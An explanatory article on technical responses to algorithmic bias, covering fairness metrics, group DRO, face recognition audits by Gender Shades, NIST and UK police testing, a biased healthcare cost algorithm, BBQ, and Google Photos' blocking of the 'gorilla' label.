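# Technical Responses to Algorithmic Bias: Accuracy, Blocklists, Feature Removal, Representation and Awareness

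## The five responses and the harms they are meant to fix

Algorithmic bias means unfair differences in how a computer system treats or depicts groups of people. Statisticians use "bias" differently, for a systematic error in an estimate or for a sample that doesn't match its population. A model can pass every check for statistical bias and still produce results that a court would call biased.

In December 2017 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the research institute AI Now, gave a keynote on bias in its social sense at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS). Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* put attendance at nearly 8,000 researchers and noted that the talk contained no equations. Crawford described bias as a skew that produces harm, and listed five technical responses to it: improve accuracy, blacklist,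 scrub to neutral, equal representation, and awareness. Most of what engineers do about bias still falls under one of those headings. The five responses act on different parts of a system.

### How a learned system is built, and where bias gets in

A learned system is a program that gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use the example of a bank that wants software to approve loans. The bank collects data on past customers, such as income and debt history. Each case also needs a label, the answer the system should learn to give, which here is whether the customer repaid the loan. With 1,000 cases, the engineers might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions, and hold back 300 for a final test.

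Next they choose a training objective, a formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. A computer then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that distance. The trained model typically gives a new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Somebody at the bank picks the threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no, and somebody acts on that answer.

Bias can get in at any of these steps, most obviously through the data. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, about 45% of the pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it are significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom, for example, when the photograph comes from Pakistan or India. Better sampling would help there, but not with text that accurately records an unequal world. A model that learns word meanings from the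 books and newspapers of one decade also learns the associations common in that decade, such as nurses with women and engineers with men.

Labels cause problems that are harder to notice, because the outcome an engineer wants to predict often can't be recorded. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but they only have records of arrests. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests, so a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk that residents pose.

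The training objective also matters because it usually averages errors over everybody, so mistakes about a small group barely affect it. A single model for everyone can also go wrong when the same input means different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag cite work on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, where phrases that might signal aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper.

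Even a finished model can seem more accurate than it is, or be used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test photographs for face analysis, so a model could perform badly on them and still get a good overall score. Courts have used tools that predict reoffending for a different purpose, to help decide the length of sentences.

Suresh and Guttag open with two hypothetical cases that show why it matters where bias enters. A medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women, adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and sees the model improve. A colleague's model for rating job applicants from their résumés rarely recommends women, and adding many more women to the data doesn't change that. The first model had too few examples, while the second had learned from biased human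 ratings, so adding more ratings of the same kind repeated the bias.

Language models go through a longer version of the same process. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which supplies its own labels. In post-training, developers adjust the model with example answers and feedback. To find when stereotypes appear, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested over 780 saved snapshots of models in training on pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. They recorded how often the model assigned the stereotyped version a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, this preference rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pre-training. It also tended to be stronger for pairs whose stereotyped wording was more common in the training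 text. The overall preference changed little during mid-training and post-training.

That is good evidence that much of the bias comes from the text and enters early. It doesn't cover everything a finished chatbot will say, because the test compares the probabilities of ready-made sentences and the models are small by 2026 standards. Bias also depends on more than the text. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of one model that differed only in the random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training), the overall score on one benchmark varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

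### Allocative and representational harm

Crawford distinguished two kinds of harm. An allocative harm happens when a system unfairly gives or withholds an opportunity or a resource. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias [Corrected]* reported the example from the talk, a hypothetical bank whose software keeps turning down women who apply for mortgages. A representational harm happens when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves it out. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for a Black-sounding name tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. Crawford argued that tying Black people to crime in this way is harmful even if nobody loses a job or any other resource.

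Each kind of harm can lead to the other. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees that advertisement may decide not to call, in which case the representational harm has caused an allocative one.

Allocative harms are much easier to measure than representational ones. According to a write-up of Crawford's talk by the technology publisher Packt, an allocation happens at a definite moment and is easy to count, while a harmful depiction gradually shapes attitudes and beliefs and is hard to formalise. Crawford divided representational harm into stereotyping, denigration (offensive labels, as when Google Photos tagged Black people as "gorillas"), failures of recognition, under-representation, and "ex-nomination", a term from cultural theory for treating the dominant group as so normal that nobody names it.

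The two-way split has lasted. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found strong agreement on what both terms mean. They found similar agreement on quality-of-service harm, in which a system works less well for some people. The standard example is a camera that can't detect a dark-skinned face. Crawford had classed this as a recognition problem, and it does have a representational side, but it is worth treating separately because it is the harm that better accuracy fixes most directly.

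### Crawford's list

Two accounts of Crawford's keynote, Packt's and *NIPS Day 2*, the Data Skeptic podcast's notes from the conference, list the same five responses in the same order. Packt gives only the names. Data Skeptic adds the note-taker's own explanation of each, and another listener understood at least one item differently. So the list is Crawford's, but the table pairs each response with a stage based on how engineers have since put these ideas into practice.

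| Response | What engineers change | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Improve accuracy | How often the model is wrong, overall or for each group | Data, training objective, testing |
| Blacklist | Which words, labels or topics can appear | Output, and sometimes the training data |
| Scrub to neutral | What information about groups the model can use | Inputs, or the model's internal numbers |
| Equal representation | The share of each group among the examples or the results | Data, output |
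| Awareness | How the system uses knowledge of groups | Training objective, threshold, instructions to the model |

A blacklist, which many engineers now call a blocklist, is the simplest of the five responses. It stops certain results from reaching the user without changing the model's internal associations. When applied to training data, it removes any document that contains a listed word.

"Scrub to neutral" is the response that the listeners describe differently. Data Skeptic took it to mean deleting inputs that should not influence a prediction. These are usually sensitive attributes, which are personal characteristics, such as race or sex, on which unequal treatment is often unlawful or thought unfair. Gizmodo described it as breaking problematic associations between words, or removing problematic data, and reported that Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality was at work. Deleting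 a column from a spreadsheet and editing the associations inside a trained model are quite different engineering tasks, and they fail in different ways.

Equal representation can also mean balancing either the examples a model learns from or what it shows, such as the number of women in image search results.

"Awareness" is the vaguest of the five responses. Data Skeptic took it to mean that the people who build these systems are alert to what might go wrong. Computer scientists also use the word more narrowly, to mean giving the system information about which group a person belongs to, or how groups differ, and then controlling how it uses that information. In this narrower sense, awareness is the opposite of scrubbing, so an engineer can't fully apply both to the same decision.

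A response can work only if it targets the stage where the harm arose, a point Suresh and Guttag make about several of these fixes. Engineers who collect more data change who is in the sample, but they implicitly assume that the labels are sound. If the labels are slanted, people have to change how they measure or annotate the outcome. If the harm comes from using one model for groups that differ, making predictions without regard to group probably won't fix it, and the engineer may need a model that accounts for the differences.

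According to Packt's summary, Crawford said that the technical responses are important and the field needs more of them, but that they won't fully address representational harm.

### Four ways to compare groups

An engineer needs numbers for each group to tell whether a response has worked on an allocative harm. Four measures are very common, and a small table can define them. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, X and Y, and approves everyone with a high score. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the lender can find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

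| | X: repays | X: defaults | Y: repays | Y: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, approved | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Low score, refused | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 50% for X (50 of 100) and 20% for Y (20 of 100).

The other measures take into account whether applicants repay, which is the positive outcome here. The *false positive rate* is the share of defaulters whom the lender approved, which is 10 of 50 (20%) in X and 4 of 68 (about 6%) in Y. The *false negative rate* is the share of good payers whom the lender refused, which is 10 of 50 (20%) in X and 16 of 32 (50%) in Y.

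A score is *calibrated* across groups if, among people who receive the same score, the same share turns out positive in every group. This score is calibrated because 80% of people with a high score repay in both X (40 of 50) and Y (16 of 20), and 20% of people with a low score repay in both groups.

So the lender is right that a high score means the same thing in both groups, and a creditworthy applicant from group Y is also right that the system is far more likely to fail people like them. In X 50 people in 100 would repay, and in Y only 32. When repayment rates differ like this, a high-or-low score that makes mistakes can't both be calibrated and have equal rates of each kind of error across the groups, except in degenerate cases such as a score that is always wrong.

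Which error hurts the person being assessed depends on what counts as positive. In lending, a false negative hurts the applicant. In tools that predict crime, the positive is a new offence, so a false positive hurts the person by wrongly marking them as dangerous. Suresh and Guttag note that police may care most about a low false negative rate, while the people being policed may care more about a low false positive rate.

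### A hiring example

Several of the responses are easier to compare using a hypothetical employer. It has records of 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and wants to use them to train a model to screen new applicants. It hired 600 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, so the selection rates were 60% and 30%. The records also show that 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B live in the north district, and the rest live in the south. Within each group, the employer hired at the same rate from both districts.

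| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 hired of 800 | 120 hired of 200 | 600 hired of 1,000 |
| Group B | 60 hired of 200 | 240 hired of 800 | 300 hired of 1,000 |
| Both groups | 540 hired of 1,000 | 360 hired of 1,000 | 900 hired of 2,000 |

The rows for the two groups show no effect of district. In both districts, 60% of group A's applicants got the job and 30% of group B's did. The bottom row shows a higher success rate in the north, 54% against 36%, only because more of group A lives there. Engineers call district a proxy, an input that isn't a sensitive attribute but is correlated with one, so a model can use it in the attribute's place.

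The records can't show whether the gap between 60% and 30% was justified. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) explains why. It separates the qualities an employer would like to judge, such as knowledge of the job, from what the employer can observe, such as years of experience. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so anyone who argues about fairness has to assume something about how they relate to the observations. One assumption, which the paper calls "what you see is what you get", is that the observations accurately reflect the qualities. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the qualities and that any gap in the records comes from somewhere else. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same two assumptions to reoffending, where the true rate usually can't be measured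 either.

Both fit the employer's table. Perhaps 600 people in A and 300 in B were suitable, and the employer picked exactly those. Or perhaps 450 in each group were suitable, in which case it hired at least 150 unsuitable people from A and rejected at least 150 suitable people from B. Tracking how its hires perform would help a little, but nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done, and the managers who rate performance may share the recruiters' prejudices. Whether an engineer closes the gap or leaves it alone, the decision relies on an assumption about the suitability of those 2,000 people.

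## Improving accuracy, overall and for each group

Engineers usually try improving accuracy first, because they would be working on it anyway. This helps when the harm consists of mistakes. But "more accurate" nearly always means more accurate on average, and the average can improve without any improvement for a particular group.

### Why a better average can widen the gap

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. It misclassifies 2% of group A (18 people) and 20% of group B (20 people), for an overall error rate of 3.8%. Engineers then halve the error rate for group A and leave group B's unchanged. The overall error rate drops to 2.9%, but the gap between the groups grows from 18 percentage points to 19.

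Ordinary training pushes in this direction because its objective here amounts to 0.9 times A's error plus 0.1 times B's. Reducing A's error by one percentage point removes nine mistakes, while the same reduction for B removes one. Training often improves accuracy for both groups, since the same change can help both. But when a change helps one group at the other's expense, A's error counts nine times as much.

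The simplest remedy is to report the error rate for each group separately. To do this, engineers need to know which group each person in the test data belongs to, and they need enough people in each group. With 100 people and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points, so engineers who test only a small group can easily miss a real gap or find one that doesn't exist.

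### Training for the worst-off group

Engineers can also change the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which looks for the model whose worst group does best:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

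Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, g for a group and P_g for the people in it. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for a person with inputs x is from the correct label y, and 𝔼 is the average over the group. The inner part finds the group with the highest average loss, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that loss.

The method's name comes from its derivation. Sagawa and colleagues wanted a model that would do well under any mixture of the groups, because nobody knows what the mixture will be once the model is in use. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst possible mixture is made up entirely of the group with the highest loss.

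In the example above, suppose the engineers could also build a second model with errors of 5% for A and 10% for B. Ordinary training would not select it, because it makes 55 mistakes per 1,000 people instead of 38. Group DRO would select it, because the worst group's error is 10% instead of 20%. The second model makes 10 fewer mistakes in B but 27 more in A. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a mistake harms each person, so the formula alone can't determine it.

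Group DRO does little by itself for very large neural networks. Such a network can memorise its training examples, so its training loss falls close to zero for every group. Group DRO then has no high-loss group to focus on, even though the network still does badly on new people from the small group. Sagawa and colleagues added stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. They either penalised large weights (the numbers a network learns in training) or stopped training early. One of their tasks was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training pictures. Across two image tasks and one language task, group DRO with stronger regularisation raised worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group for which it is lowest) by 10 to 40 percentage points, and average accuracy stayed high.

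The method needs group labels for the training data, which many organisations don't have. It also assumes that the labels are about equally reliable in every group. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has far more wrong labels than the others, the model may fit those errors.

### The Gender Shades audits

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed that average accuracy can obscure large differences between groups. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. Existing sets of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, so they made their own set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They graded skin tone on a scale that dermatologists use.

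The programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time over the whole set. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Reporting results by sex alone or by skin tone alone would have shown only part of this gap, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test to measure the effect of the publicity. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's was down to about 1.5%, while IBM's was still about 17%. They also tested two companies that weren't in the first audit. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. The comparison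 isn't a controlled experiment, since the companies differed in other ways too, but it suggests that the errors were quite fixable and that the companies hadn't been checking for them.

### Face recognition in NIST's tests

Guessing a person's sex from a photograph is a different task from face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition algorithms for years, and they have become extremely good. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the NIST scientist who runs the tests, said that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed 100% of the time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old and the new one is of reasonable quality. Grother listed exceptions, including twins and demographic differences.

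The demographic differences are mostly in false positives. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return a match anyway. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how the agency measures it. The database holds border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults, and NIST searches it with higher-quality photographs from application offices. NIST compares eight groups: men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, with country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. For each algorithm, it sets the score threshold so that the false positive rate for Eastern European women is 0.2%, then applies the same threshold to everyone.

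Algorithms differ widely on this test. In one of NIST's examples, no group has a false match rate more than three times that of Eastern European women. In another, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times higher, and around 40% of searches for an East Asian woman who isn't in the database return somebody else. Part of this difference arises because the database contains over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so there are more chances of a false match. After allowing for this, the rate is still about 60 times higher.

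Searching a large database magnifies small differences in error rates between groups, because every extra face is another chance for a false match. NIST gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in a database. The algorithm wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. Multiplying these rates by the number of women and men in the database gives a false positive rate of roughly 20% for women and 0.8% for men. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, about 200 women and 8 men will get a false match, even though women are only a fifth of the database.

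NIST finds that the leading face recognition algorithms produce more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. These disadvantages add up for people who belong to more than one of these groups. For an algorithm from March 2023, Grother reported a false match in about 1 in 72 comparisons between Nigerian women over 65, compared with 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35.

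False negatives, where the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, vary less between groups than false positives do. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes them largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or pictures of very tall people taken with a camera that nobody adjusted for their height. Better lighting helps reduce these errors. False positives happen even with excellent photographs, and NIST attributes them to developers not training their algorithms on diverse enough faces or to equalise false positives across groups. Some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

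There is some evidence that more accurate face recognition algorithms also tend to be less biased. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined demographic effects across many algorithms, and NIST noted that in database searches the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. But a developer can rank very high overall and still leave large gaps between groups, and NIST reports that leading algorithms generally do distribute their errors unevenly. NIST advises operators to know their own algorithm and to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

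### UK police systems

Tests in Britain show what happens when an operator follows that advice. UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software they were using, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and added one picture of each to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. It then searched for the volunteers using other photographs of them, with and without their picture in the database.

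When the right person was in the database and the laboratory applied no threshold, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, which left almost no room for bias on that measure. Differences appeared when the laboratory set a threshold, below which the software returns nobody.

| Ethnic group | False positives at threshold 0.8 | Correct matches found at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
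| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The gap was worst for Black women, whose false positive rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test, but it also reduced the share of correct matches found to 91.9%, and the misses were still uneven across groups. A miss may harm a victim, though it does little harm to a suspect. A false positive mainly affects someone whose custody photograph is already on file, by putting them on a list of possible suspects.

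Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported, from documents it had seen with the Guardian, that the bias had been known for over a year. Police forces had successfully argued for overturning a measure that addressed it, after complaining that they were getting fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, hadn't heard about the problem. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

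The Home Office replied that trained staff check every possible match, and that it had bought a new algorithm which can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Human checks offer less protection than this reply suggests, because Grother rates algorithms far above people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained or looking at a demographic group new to them. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026.

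Newer software seems better. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that the version in the police database dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated its software several times since. In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published a test of Apollo 4, a Corsight system that compares faces in live video with a watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant demographic differences at two of the three thresholds considered, 55 and 63, but gives no such result for the lowest, 50. A test with a few hundred volunteers can also miss a modest difference, so these results don't show that the system is equally accurate for every group. But they are good evidence, at those two thresholds, against gaps as large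 as the ones in the Cognitec test.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

All these tests have a right answer to check against, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. But many systems predict something that only stands in for what their users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these, commercial software that a US hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the reasoning that sicker people need more treatment.

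The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Among patients who scored high enough for the hospital to identify them automatically, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. In a simulation that removed this disparity, the Black share of that group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

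More accuracy would not have helped, since even a perfect forecast of costs would have ranked the patients in much the same way. Reporting errors by group would not have revealed the problem either, if the engineers had measured those errors against actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had records of the patients' health. They worked with the manufacturer to change the target to a combination of predicted cost and predicted health, and an index of the bias fell by 84%. Changing the label reduced an allocative harm that neither group DRO nor a larger dataset would have reduced.

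### Are larger models less biased?

Many people hope that bias will shrink as models grow and learn from more data. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) found support for this in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images Without Supervision*. They trained an image model with 10 billion parameters on about a billion random public Instagram pictures, without labels. Compared with models trained on ImageNet, it was fairer across sex and skin tone, attached fewer harmful labels to people, and was better at recognising household objects from a wider range of countries.

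*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) found that training on more data can make some biases worse. The researchers tested 14 models that match pictures to text, some trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and others on 2 billion. They showed the models portraits and had them choose from a list of labels that included "criminal" and the names of apes. With more data, the models became less likely to choose an ape. But the probability of choosing "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men among the larger models, while it fell by 20% and 47% among the smaller ones.

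The two studies are compatible. Goyal and colleagues used pictures alone, and a wider variety of pictures should help a model recognize faces and objects it has rarely seen. The models that Birhane and colleagues tested also learned from captions, so the extra data included more of what people write about each other, and the larger models may have learned it more thoroughly. Scale seems likely to reduce recognition errors, but its effect on stereotypes depends on what the additional data contains.

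For language models, a common test is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish, Chen and colleagues published in 2022. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported BBQ results in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Each item describes two people from different groups and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer. For example, one item describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone and asks who wasn't comfortable using it. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

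BBQ produces an accuracy figure and a bias score for each version. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions, correctly saying "can't tell" to 90 and naming a person in the other 10. If 8 of those 10 answers follow the stereotype, a share of 0.8, the balance between stereotyped and other answers is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Multiplying this by the 10% of questions that the model got wrong gives a bias score of 0.06, or 6%. A score of zero means no lean either way, and a negative score means that most of the errors go against the stereotype.

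Both versions matter because a model that always answered "can't tell" would get only the ambiguous questions right. A model can also have a low bias score while making many mistakes, so long as they don't favour the stereotype. Because the test only involves picking one of three answers, BBQ provides little evidence about what stories a model would write or which of two similar job applicants it would recommend.

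## Blocking offensive words, labels and outputs

When a product's output is offensive to someone, the company wants to stop that output the same day, but retraining the model is slow. A blocklist can stop it that quickly because it filters the output of the existing model.

### How an output blocklist works

A product team often decides what goes on the list, adding entries as complaints come in. Some lists have a more formal origin. According to Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), LlamaGuard 3, a Meta model that screens text, uses 14 categories of harm from a working group of industry, academic, policy and civil society representatives.

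The system then produces an output as usual, and a separate filter checks it before the user sees it. The simplest filter looks for exact words, so an entry for "ape" won't catch "apes". Engineers can add plurals, misspellings and other variants, but if the filter looks for "ape" anywhere in a word, it will also block "grape" and "landscape". A more flexible filter uses a classifier, a second model that scores how likely a text is to be hateful, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7. A written policy or a set of labelled examples then replaces the word list.

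When the filter finds a match, it can suppress the output, replace it with something neutral, or make the system refuse the request. Users may not notice suppression, because an empty search page looks the same whether no matching photos exist or the company has blocked the word.

Every such filter blocks some harmless content and misses some harmful content that is phrased differently. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes an example of both, though one unrelated to bias. A user complained that searching their own pictures for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" returned nothing, even though they said the drug was legal where they lived. Searching for "hemp" brought the pictures up. Google could block "hemp" too, but then people looking for their photos of hemp rope or fabric would also get no results.

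### Google Photos and gorillas

The best-known blocklist in this field dates from the summer of 2015, when Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google's new Photos app had automatically labelled pictures of him and a Black friend "gorillas". In the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, the Google executive Yonatan Zunger called this "100% not OK" and described two longer-term fixes: better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a set of words to be careful about in photos of people. Meanwhile, Google removed the gorilla label from the app, which Android Authority described at the time as at least a temporary solution.

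The block lasted for years. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that searches of a large collection of animal pictures returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* describes a smaller test that the New York Times ran in 2023 with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates.

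Apple's photo app had much the same gap. In the New York Times test, it returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Google's spokesperson said the company had stopped its own app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature that uses its Gemini language models, and combined it with the older search. A simple query can get results from the old system while Gemini works on a fuller answer. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or general unreliability, since people complain about its other searches as well. No one seems to have published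 a repeat of the 2023 test on Ask Photos, so it's unclear whether the block is still in place.

### When a block is the right choice

Google's decision to block the label "gorilla" was quite reasonable, even though its app still couldn't find gorillas eight years later. In ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), Zunger mentioned that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs. An accuracy score counts "dog" and "gorilla" as one mistake each. But labelling a Black person a gorilla is far more harmful, because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries.

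Suppose a correct label is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one does harm *h*, and the label is right with probability *p*. On average, showing the label does more good than harm only if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be right more than half the time for the label to be worth using. If the harm is 9,999 times larger than the benefit, the model has to be right more than 99.99% of the time. Engineers would need tens of thousands of test pictures to confirm that accuracy, and they would have to confirm it for dark-skinned people in particular. If they can't, the safest confidence threshold is one the model never reaches, which amounts to removing the label.

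The size of the service matters too. According to Shah, Google Photos has over 1.5 billion monthly users and trillions of files. If the app made this mistake on only one picture in a billion, it would still make it 1,000 times for every trillion pictures. The drawback of blocking the label is that some people can't search for their safari photos.

Blocklists also have practical advantages. An engineer can add a word in minutes, and the label stays blocked even if the next version of the model makes the same mistake. The company can read through its own list, while outsiders usually have to test one word after another, which is how journalists worked out what Google Photos was blocking.

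Gmail's Smart Compose feature, which suggests how to finish a sentence, was another good place for Google to use a blocklist. Reuters reported in *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool* (2018) that a Google researcher typed a sentence about meeting an investor and got the suggestion "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried other fixes, found none of them good enough, and stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. Almost nobody loses anything from this, because users can still type "him" or "her" themselves.

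### The error underneath

A blocklist does not change the model. A photo app that mistakes a person for a gorilla will still confuse the two after engineers remove the "gorilla" label, and the same error can appear under a different label.

An Apple user described the harmless version of this in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019). Searching for "monkey" found nothing, but searching for "animals" found the monkey pictures, so Apple's software had evidently recognised them as animals.

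*Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, by Kayser-Bril, describes how AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, investigated a complaint about an iPhone. The phone had put a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters under "Animal", but not a slightly modified version with lighter skin. Google's image service likewise labelled only the darker version "Mammal". Darkening the skin of other cartoon characters was usually enough to make Google's service label them as animals.

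The images differed in little except skin colour, and the result changed with it, which is good evidence that something was still wrong with the models. But the images were cartoons, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the error happens to real people. One of Kayser-Bril's white colleagues also said that an iPhone had once labelled her children "Animal".

A company also can't block every label that might cause offence. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos*, the photographer William Damien describes searching an iPhone for "dog" in 2025 and getting a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana. Apple can do without the label "gorilla", but its photo app would be much less useful if it couldn't find dogs. Damien also had no way to report the mistake and could only delete the picture.

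Some blocks are narrower. Google's image service once labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", then labelled it "tool" after AlgorithmWatch lightened the skin. According to Kayser-Bril, Google now shows "gun" only when the software's confidence is very high. This keeps the label for clear pictures of guns, but it doesn't block wrong labels that the software assigns with very high confidence.

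Another option is to block animal labels only in pictures that contain people, which is roughly what Zunger had in mind. This would have worked on the iPhone cartoons, because Apple's software had labelled them "People" as well as "Animals". But it would also block the correct label for a dog in a family photo, and it would fail whenever the software didn't detect the person. That probably happens more often with dark-skinned faces, which Google had promised to recognise better.

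### Lists that block talk about race

Words are harder to block than picture labels because the same word can appear in an insult and in a complaint about the insult. A company that wants to avoid controversy may therefore block people who object to racism.

*Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (The Markup, 2021) reports that Google blocked "Black Lives Matter" as a keyword for finding YouTube videos to advertise on, but allowed "White lives matter". This made it harder for advertisers to find videos about racial justice and pay to advertise on them.

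Google could quickly correct any single entry on such a list, but somebody has to think of comparing the entries to notice that they are inconsistent. A list that grows one complaint at a time can easily end up treating two sides of an argument differently without anybody intending it.

### Classifiers that react to identity terms

Many classifiers have learned something close to a list of words, though they are meant to improve on blocklists by considering the whole text. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to commercial moderation services, which websites use to decide which posts to remove. The services came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that makes the tool Perspective.

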